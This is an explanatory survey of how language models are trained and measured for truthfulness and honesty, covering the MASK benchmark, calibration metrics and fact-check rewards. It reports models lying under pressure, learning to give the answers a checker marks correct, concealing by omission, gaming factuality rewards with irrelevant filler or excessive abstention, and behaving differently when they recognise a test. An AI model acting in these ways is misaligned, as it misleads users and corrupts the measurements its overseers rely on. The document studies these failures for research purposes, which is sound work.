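# Training Language Models on Truth Labels or on Their Own Beliefs

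## What truth labels and model beliefs are, and when they pull apart

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text (pre-training), then train it further to shape how it answers (post-training). In post-training, they must decide what counts as a good answer. They can reward the model for saying what is true, or for saying what it believes and expressing only as much confidence as it has.

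Rewarding a model for making true statements requires truth labels. A truth label marks a statement as true or false, and it comes from a checker outside the model, which can be an answer key, a program, a retrieval system that searches for evidence, another model or a human rater. Checkers make errors, so a label can be wrong. A model's belief is what it treats as most probably true. Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they estimate them from the model's behaviour or from its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes.

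### The basic training methods

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to be more likely to produce those answers word for word.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, some procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward only approximates what the developers want, so a model can drift into answers that score well but help nobody. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual safeguard, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. A larger β keeps the model closer to that starting point.

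Preference training starts with people comparing answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two answers raters would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. Preferences are only a rough guide to truth. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, recounts the results for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with RLHF. On tasks with a source text, it added information missing from the source at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3. Despite this improvement, raters can still prefer a false answer if they cannot see the error.

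Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a model's answers to the same question. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes it as widely used. The model writes several answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training moves the model towards answers with a positive advantage. If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, the reward gives training no direction on that question.

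### Truthfulness, honesty and the four cases

Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty more precisely, calling an answer honest if no other answer is more probable given the model's own picture of the world. In a call for research proposals, the AI researcher Owain Evans illustrated the difference between truthfulness and honesty with the shape of the Earth. The example can be extended to all four combinations, in which an answer is truthful and honest, only truthful, only honest, or neither.

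| | The model believes the statement | The model disbelieves the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | It believes the Earth is round and says so. | It believes the Earth is flat but says "round" to do well on a science quiz. |
| **The statement is false** | It believes the Earth is flat and says so: a mistake. | It believes the Earth is round but says "flat": a lie. |

An honest person can be wrong because they have bad information or because they misjudge good information. Friedl and colleagues describe two honest football referees who make these mistakes. The first relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and passes on one of their rare errors. Nobody with the same information could have done better. The second has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call.

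A truth label fully rewards a true statement that the model disbelieves. The statement looks harmless, but the habit behind it should worry a developer, because a model that says "round" to please quiz markers also has reason to follow them on the questions they get wrong. Factuality and honesty do seem to diverge in practice. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluated models for Dutch government use, found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and honesty scores, and GPT-5 ranked first on factuality and last on honesty.

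A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, whether or not the model has grounds to doubt it. Researchers use the word in many ways. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The paper proposes reserving the word for confident errors and sorting those into two kinds by asking the same question in other words. If some rewording brings out the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion, named after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (People answer "two" although they know it was Noah.) If no rewording helps, the error is a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it.

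Concealment is withholding or contradicting something the model represents as true, including its own failures. A model can conceal by staying silent as well as by lying. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, separate outright fabrication from omission and from true statements that mislead through framing. All 50 of the benchmarks they surveyed test fabrication, but only 18% test omission. The paper also shows that the same false sentence can have different causes. For example, a model might tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it because it lacks the information, because it has seen the negative trials but learned in training that agreeing with users is rewarded, or because it has a goal that the user's false belief would serve. A truth label marks the sentence false in all three cases without identifying the cause.

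### Why paying for truth often pays for belief

Truth labels can still produce honesty. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise, and the model assigns probability p to its being true. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. The answer with the highest expected reward is therefore the one the model believes most.

Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia and gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the model expects an average reward of 0.6 from always answering "Canberra". Spreading its answers in proportion to its beliefs would get 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A model that maximises this reward therefore reports the answer it believes is most likely, even though the reward contains no term for belief. Friedl and colleagues make the same point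 with a referee. An infallible video review checks his calls after the match, so his best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely, and he is honest even when his call is wrong.

The argument has two limits. First, it covers only the model's top answer. A model that is 60% sure and a model that is 99% sure both answer "Canberra", and neither gets more reward for stating its confidence. Second, it treats the model's beliefs as fixed, but training changes the model. If the model had given Sydney the 0.6 probability instead, the label would still have rewarded "Canberra", and enough repetition would have taught the model to give that answer. The reward would be the same whether training had changed the model's belief or only its answer.

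It also depends on assumptions, the first of which is that the label is correct. Random errors matter little here. If the checker flips one verdict in ten at random, the expected reward becomes 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives 0.58, 0.34 and 0.18 for the three cities, so Canberra still has the highest expected reward.

Errors that the model can predict are much worse. Suppose the model assigns 90% probability to the answer key listing Sydney as Australia's capital, because it has learned that this key repeats popular misconceptions. "Sydney" then has an expected reward of 0.9 and "Canberra" at most 0.1, so the answer with the highest expected reward is one the model believes is probably false. Friedl and colleagues call a model an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer the checker would mark correct. They prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot rule out such a model with certainty, even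 when every training label is right.

Training also needs a suitable reward for abstention (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know"). Call this reward s. The model then does best to answer only when its strongest belief exceeds s. If s is 0, the same as for a wrong answer, even a guess believed at 0.1 scores better on average than admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations persist because grading rewards guessing over acknowledging uncertainty in this way. If s is too high, the model withholds answers that are probably right, as the model in the example does with Canberra when s is 0.7.

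### What the outside label does in each method

Training methods differ in how vulnerable they are to these failures, and the clearest way to group them is by what they use the outside label for.

| Job of the outside label | Method | When training needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the answer | Fact-checking rewards | Throughout |
| Scores the stated confidence | Calibration rewards | Throughout |
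| Trains a probe | Rewards from activation probes | When building the probe |
| Absent | Self-agreement rewards, coherence training | Never, though testing the result still does |

A fact-checking reward turns a checker's verdicts on the claims in an answer into a score, so the arithmetic above applies to it. In a variant, the model answers and then writes an honesty report stating what went wrong. An outside judge scores the report, and the answer is rewarded separately.

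Rewarding calibration with a proper scoring rule requires truth labels, even though the model does best by reporting its own beliefs. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence are true. A proper scoring rule encourages this by rewarding probability reports so that the expected reward is highest when the model reports its actual probability. As Friedl and colleagues point out, the rule takes the true outcome as an input alongside the reported probabilities, and in training that outcome is a truth label. If the answer key is biased, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the probability that the key will mark the claim true.

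A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as the truth of a claim, from a model's activations. It is typically trained on labelled claims and can then score unlabelled ones. The remaining methods use only what the model itself produces. Self-agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when asked one question repeatedly, and a self-agreement reward uses that rate as the measure of confidence. Coherence training uses labels that the model generated, chosen to be logically consistent and to predict one another. Neither of these two methods has a checker whose errors the model could learn, but nothing outside the model can correct a falsehood it holds consistently.

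### The early case for each standard

The choice between truth and belief predates most of these methods. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued that standards for AI speech should demand truthfulness, not just honesty. Their main reason was practical, since truthfulness can be checked by comparing a statement with the world, without knowing what the system believes. Checking honesty requires that knowledge, and a developer who wanted a system to lie could make it too opaque to read. They also described a loophole they called strategic delusion, in which a system rewarded for both honesty and some convenient falsehood can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Responsibility for a falsehood can also become diffuse in a large system, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false.

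No system can be right every time, so Evans and colleagues proposed to penalise only negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Hilton defends this restriction in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, arguing that it separates failures of alignment from failures of knowledge. A model may state an ordinary falsehood only because it did not know better, but it could have avoided a negligent one.

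The simplest argument for honesty is that it is always attainable. Friedl and colleagues observe that truthfulness may be too demanding a standard for a system with limited information, while any system with beliefs can report its best guess. Evans's call for proposals adds a use for honesty that matters more as models improve. When an AI system's actions have consequences too complex for people to evaluate, the system's own report of what it expects to happen could be used in the training reward. Truthfulness has less of a practical advantage in such cases because nobody can check the report against the world. *Truthful AI* acknowledges this difficulty, comparing future human raters to a hunter-gatherer asked whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. Its case for truthfulness seems strongest where competent people can check a system's statements, and the case for honesty seems strongest where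 nobody can.

### What it means for a model to believe something

We can define honesty for a model only as clearly as we can define its beliefs. Evans asks whether GPT-3 knows that the answer to a question is "yes" if it can accurately predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no". Evans and colleagues suggest that a good way of ascribing beliefs to a system should predict what the system does where it acts competently, and should correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. These two criteria could lead us to ascribe different beliefs to the same system, and no accepted theory settles which should take priority.

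Experimenters use working criteria for belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting deception, counts a model as believing a statement if it meets any of several criteria. One is that the model predicts well on training text that it could not predict well without having absorbed the statement as true. This criterion is sensible for a fact with a known training history, but it helps little with a new conclusion about an unfamiliar problem. Role-play adds a further difficulty, because a character may assert things that the underlying model represents as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on earlier work that treats a chatbot's conversation as the performance of a character.

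Models seem to understand the rule that speakers may assert only what they believe. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested how models reason about a speaker called Robin, and their judgements fitted this rule best. However, recognising the rule in someone else's speech is weak evidence that a model follows it.

A model's belief may also shift with the wording of a question. For the median question among the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues identified, a Gemma model answered only 17% of 30 paraphrases correctly, and a Llama model 13%. The models had the knowledge in some form, but if belief is what a model treats as most probably true, five correct answers in thirty are weak evidence that it believed the truth all along and failed to report it.

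## Measuring accuracy and honesty separately

When a model makes more true statements after training, its developer cannot tell from that alone whether it learned more or became more willing to say what it already believed. To separate the two, the developer needs to record three things for each test question: the truth label, an estimate of the model's belief, and the model's statement in the situation that matters, such as a conversation with a customer. Comparing the belief with the label measures accuracy, and comparing the statement with the belief measures honesty. Most factual tests compare the statement with the label, so they do not separate accuracy from honesty.

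Suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false questions. It believes the right answer on 60 of them, and it states the opposite of its belief one time in five, whether the belief is right or wrong. It makes 56 true statements, 48 by reporting correct beliefs and 8 by misreporting wrong ones. If training raises the number of correct beliefs to 90 without changing how often the model lies, the total rises to 74 (72 + 2). If training instead stops the lying without changing the model's beliefs, the total rises to 60. A developer who counted only true statements would see a gain of 18 from the improved accuracy and a gain of 4 from perfect honesty.

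*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers often make this mistake. Its example is a 2023 evaluation in which Anthropic defined honesty as "providing accurate and factual information", a test that a model can pass by knowing more. To avoid the mistake, a developer needs to make both comparisons before and after training, using the same questions and settings.

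### Four ways to estimate a belief

The easiest way to estimate what a model believes is to ask it a neutral question, with no role to play and nothing to gain from a false answer. This method assumes that the reply is honest. A model that has learned to always give the answer in the answer key, like the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe, would do so here too and look perfectly honest. Kim and colleagues also found that paraphrasing a question can change the reply, so a careful evaluator asks related questions and checks that the answers are consistent.

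Repeated sampling takes the model's most common answer as its belief and the share of replies that give that answer as the strength of the belief. If 14 of 20 replies name Canberra, the estimate is 0.7. However, a model can be consistent without having good grounds, since it may repeat a misconception that is common in its training text in all 20 replies. The share also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, so it seems certain of everything.

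An evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is, but the model may write "90%" out of habit, whatever its actual confidence. To get sincere probabilities from people, economists pay them according to a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot receive the payment and might not care about money if it could. A training reward can replace the payment, but training with it also changes the model.

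Probes read a model's activations rather than its words. Their typical error is to pick up some other property that accompanies truth in the training examples. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained on simple statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, even though the probes had also trained on other negated sentences.

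Negations are easy to add to a dataset, but other confusions are harder to remove. Building a probe requires examples with undisputed answers, and in those examples the true statements are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that learned one of these properties instead of truth would pass every test on settled facts but could fail on disputed questions, where developers most want to know what the model believes. The risk is greater when the probe's output is used as a training reward.

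### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating a model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Only settled questions can test this, which rules out asking whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct or whether most people benefit from multivitamins.

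Coherence requires the readings to fit together. A strong belief that Paris is in France should come with a strong disbelief that it is not, and rephrasing a sentence should not change the reading. An evaluator can check this without knowing any answers. For example, the probabilities that the Milky Way has an even or an odd number of stars should add up to 1, even though nobody knows which is true. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because a reading of "most Westerners believe this" could be about as coherent as a reading of "this is true".

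Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, a method's success on settled facts is no reason to trust its readings on open questions. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity in current models. Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the direction separating true from false activations differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

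Use requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations and checking how the output changes. If pushing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the model was probably using that state as a belief.

Uniformity seems the most important of the four criteria for choosing a training target, and the least secure. A developer can check accuracy only where reliable labels exist, and has to rely on uniformity everywhere else. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there might be no state in a language model that meets the criteria, in which case they think it would be much less useful to talk about the model's beliefs.

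### MASK: asking with and without pressure

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) estimates a model's beliefs by asking it neutral questions, and does not address its internal states. Ren and colleagues built it from about 1,500 examples. They published 1,000 and held back 500 to detect models that had merely adapted to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard page, illustrates this with the question of whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo.

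1. The evaluator asks the question neutrally three times. If the answers agree and the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, two related questions follow. Any inconsistency means that the model has no stable belief on the point.
2. In a separate prompt, the evaluator gives the model a reason to say something false. It might, for example, have to write publicity for an attraction that does not exist. The prompt must not offer new evidence, because that could change the belief itself.
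3. A judge model converts each reply into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the two positions. A match counts as honest and a mismatch as a lie. Evasive replies and missing beliefs go into a separate category.

One group of examples doesn't use the neutral questions. In these examples, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell a false story, so the evaluator already knows what the model has reason to believe.

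Ren and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time. In a follow-up that removed the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases marked as honest or as lies. These checks suggest that most of the contradictions are real, although a gap of a few points between two models could come from the judge's errors. MASK counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, not concealment by omission.

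In their 2025 study of 27 models, Ren and colleagues' main result was that larger models, as measured by the computing used to train them, tended to know more but lie more often. The rank correlation between training compute and accuracy was 0.87, and the correlation between training compute and honesty was −0.60, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

Part of the decline comes from how honesty is usually scored. The score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model scores higher if it has no belief to contradict. The table gives percentages for four models from the study; the last two columns follow from the others by subtraction.

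| Model | Accurate belief | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | 1 − lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 57.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 27.1 | 43.5 | 29.4 | 56.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 |

Llama 3.2 1B has the best score in the last column because it rarely takes a definite position. From the 8B Llama to the 70B one, honest answers and lies both become more common, so one could report the change as an improvement or a decline. When Ren and colleagues removed the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation with size weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared under a stricter measure that counts a lie if any of ten attempts contains one. *The MASK Benchmark*, a forum post announcing the benchmark, concludes only that honesty does not improve with scale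 and leaves open whether it gets worse.

Honesty can improve without new knowledge. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, added a vector to a model's activations while it answered, pushing them towards the pattern that honest prompts produce. This raised the honesty score of Llama 3.1 8B on MASK from 20.8 to 38.0 without retraining. The initial 20.8 is close to the 18.8 in the table's "Honest" column but far from the 76.5 in its last column, so readers need to check which measure a paper uses for "honesty". Training can help too, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its lying.

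### Scores for 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model had a lower honesty rate on MASK than other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. When the system prompt told it to, the model was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning identified the claims as false but described the request as "low-harm". A single honesty score would hide the difference between this result and that of the card's automated audit, which simulates a wide range of conversations. The audit found the model somewhat more honest with users than its predecessors and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

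Writing a conspiracy theory on request is a lie only if someone could take it as the model's own view. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a modified test, MASK-Rectified, which does not count obvious role-play as lying. Grok 4.6 was dishonest in 1.90% of cases on this test, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5. The rate for Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025 was 71.9%, which the critical forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* contrasts with the company's own limit of 50%. The change in grading accounts for an unknown part of the difference, so it is unclear from these figures how much more honest Grok has become.

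Scores also depend on other test conditions. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, which uses the private examples and has top scores of about 96%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% when it reasoned before answering and 72% when it did not. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, and criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the behaviour changed. Those transcripts come from a different test, but MASK has the same problem, because a model that recognises the pressure prompt as a test may be more honest there than elsewhere.

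### Measures of hallucination

MASK tests one proposition at a time, but an ordinary answer may contain dozens of claims. To score a long answer, an evaluator splits it into claims and has a checker label each one. Claim-level precision is the fraction of claims that are supported. A claim counts as supported if the checker finds evidence for it, so a true claim can fail if the checker's sources lack that evidence.

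Precision can rise because a model says less. Suppose a model writes a short biography with 20 claims. Ten are basic facts, such as nationality and occupation, and nine of those are right. The other ten are details, such as dates and prizes, and five of those are right. After training, the model writes only the ten basic claims, so its precision rises from 70% to 90%.

| | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
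|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| After training, details omitted | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| A real gain in knowledge, for comparison | 18 | 2 | 90% |

The shorter biography has the same precision as the one by a model that learned more, yet no claim in it has been corrected. The counts of correct and incorrect claims show this difference, but not whether the omission was honest. If the model thought each omitted detail had a one-half probability of being true, leaving the details out was reasonable. If it was confident of the five true ones and dropped them because long answers had earned less reward, it withheld things it believed. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate estimate of the model's beliefs.

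The corresponding measure for short questions is the abstention rate, the share of questions that the model declines to answer. An error rate is hard to interpret without it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions on a multilingual test incorrectly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, and calls the model well calibrated. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. Abstaining that often to avoid errors might be sensible, but these figures do not establish that the model is well calibrated.

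Some tests combine the counts into one number. Anthropic reports the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below the older Mythos 5, but the difference is within the margin of error. The newer model abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and these two increases nearly cancel out in the net score.

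Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and actual success. The evaluator groups claims by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that are true, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

calibration error = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 60 claims at 90% confidence, of which 45 are true, and 40 claims at 60% confidence, of which 24 are true. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

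A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The usual measure of this ranking ability is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three correct claims have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct claim ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

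A model can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every claim has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. If it privately considers some of those claims almost certain and others doubtful, it is also concealing its beliefs, even though its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Conversely, a model that is right half the time and states 95% for every correct claim and 90% for every incorrect one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly overconfident.

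### Readings to take for a training run

Before and after training, a developer should record the accuracy of neutral answers, the shares of honest, false and evasive answers under pressure, the counts of correct and incorrect claims, the abstention rate, the calibration error and the AUROC. The test questions should be ones that the model did not train on, plus some whose training labels the developer knows to be wrong. Some patterns are informative:

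- Neutral answers become more accurate, but the model contradicts them under pressure as often as before. It has gained knowledge and shows no gain in honesty.
- Accuracy stays the same while lies give way to honest answers. This is the best behavioural evidence of greater honesty, provided that the neutral answers reflect what the model believes.
- Lies fall and evasive answers rise by the same amount. The model has learned to avoid the subject.
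- Precision rises while the number of correct claims falls. At least part of the gain probably comes from saying less.
- Calibration error falls and AUROC does not move. The model has adjusted its general level of confidence without getting better at spotting its own errors.
- Neutral answers move towards labels that the developer knows to be wrong. The model is learning the checker's mistakes, either as beliefs or as answers to give.

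## Rewarding answers that pass a fact-check

Claim-level precision, the share of an answer's claims that a checker finds evidence for, can serve as a training reward as well as a test score. One round of such training has six steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A second model splits each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information.
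3. A search program retrieves passages about each claim from Wikipedia or the web.
4. A checker model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
5. A formula turns the verdicts into one number per answer.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually GRPO, makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely.

### The scorers and their errors

Steps 2 to 4 come from methods for testing finished models. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. They checked individual claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A system's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in the answers it gives, which was 58.3% for ChatGPT. Refusals don't count, and omissions don't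 lower the score.

Checking by hand cost about $4 an answer. An automated version came within 2 percentage points of the human score for each system, if the researchers chose the best checker for that system. These scores are averages over many answers, so a false claim that wrongly passes can cancel out a true one that wrongly fails. But a training reward has to rank individual answers, and Min and colleagues caution that their estimator is imperfect on individual judgments. When ChatGPT was the checker, most of its errors were passing unsupported claims.

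FActScore suits biographies, in which nearly every sentence states a checkable fact. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built VeriScore for more varied text. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim and uses up to ten results to judge it. Scoring 400 answers using commercial models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each. Song and colleagues also trained smaller, free models for the job. The verifier among these reached an F1 score of 0.841 against human verdicts (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and its maximum is 1).

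### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) turned VeriScore into a reward for online training, in which the checker scores new answers as the model produces them. The run had about 4,000 questions with four answers each. The original program took two minutes an answer, so checking all 16,000 one after another would have taken 533 hours. Processing the claims in parallel on 32 GPUs cut the time to under five seconds an answer.

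If an answer has T claims and the checker supports F of them, its reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. In the third, W is 1 if a judge model rates the answer as better than the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

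The reward includes a detail term because rewarding precision alone can teach the model to leave out claims that are probably true. Suppose an answer has 19 claims, of which 14 will pass, so the first term is 14/20, or 0.70. Adding a claim with a 60% chance of passing, by the model's estimate, would lower the expected value to 14.6/21, or 0.695, so the model does slightly better by leaving it out. In general, adding a claim raises the expected first term only if the claim's chance of passing is higher than the term's current value, no matter how much the reader needs the claim.

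The relevance term guards against the opposite problem of adding true statements that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, weighting the terms differently for each. The win rate is how often a GPT-4o judge chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

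| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

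When precision was the only reward, the number of supported claims rose, contrary to the warning in the paper's introduction that rewarding factuality alone produces much shorter and less detailed answers. The judge still rated the answers lower, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Rewarding detail made this worse. Adding a relevance term to the reward fixed it, and the main model was trained without a detail term (λ = 0).

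That model improved on all six test sets:

| Test set | Precision before | Precision after | Supported claims before | Supported claims after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 | 47.1% |
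| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 | 52.8% |

The model made more supported claims on every set, so it did more than delete its errors. Factory-Hard had the largest gain but also the only win rate below 50%, which suggests that some of the new claims there were irrelevant. Preference training (DPO) on pairs of more and less accurate answers reached almost the same average precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

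A later reproducibility study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), found that true but irrelevant filler persists under a reward of this kind. For every method that answered at length, filler appeared in about two fifths of the long answers, and the reward rose with the amount of filler because the relevance term was too weak. For example, under the formula above, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 gets 10/21, or 0.48, from the first term. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises that to 20/31, or 0.65. The gain of 0.17 is more than the 0.1 the answer could lose by becoming less relevant.

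One remedy, used in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) for a medical model, is to merge claims that mean the same thing and weight each remaining claim by how central it is to the answer.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed partial credit. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. The checker reads the whole answer at once, which makes it two to four times faster than checking claim by claim. Adding filler cannot raise the reward above 1, and every extra statement is another chance of error.

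This binary reward cut the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3 8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while a VeriScore reward cut it to 40.6%. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model rates helpfulness, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. But the VeriScore reward in this comparison seems to have had no relevance term, so the result does not show that the binary reward beats the full three-part formula.

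Training cut the model's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong. On short questions, the model learned to abstain, declining 55.2% of those in PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying popularity. The share it got wrong fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the researchers made it guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the 20.2% before training. Training apparently taught the model when to abstain, with little effect on its factual knowledge.

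The reward for "I don't know" is 1, the same as for a correct answer. A model optimized only for this reward would therefore always abstain, or write so little that nothing could contradict it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, with strength β, prevents this if β is large enough. At β = 0.001, training produced short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented them. The method thus depends on a starting model that already gives useful answers and on a β large enough to preserve them.

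The gains also vary between experiments. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with the VeriScore and binary rewards. Average scores changed by less than a point on Qwen3 4B and 8B, and rose by about 6.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Their score combines precision with the number of supported claims, so shortening an answer raises it less. Their training questions were also different.

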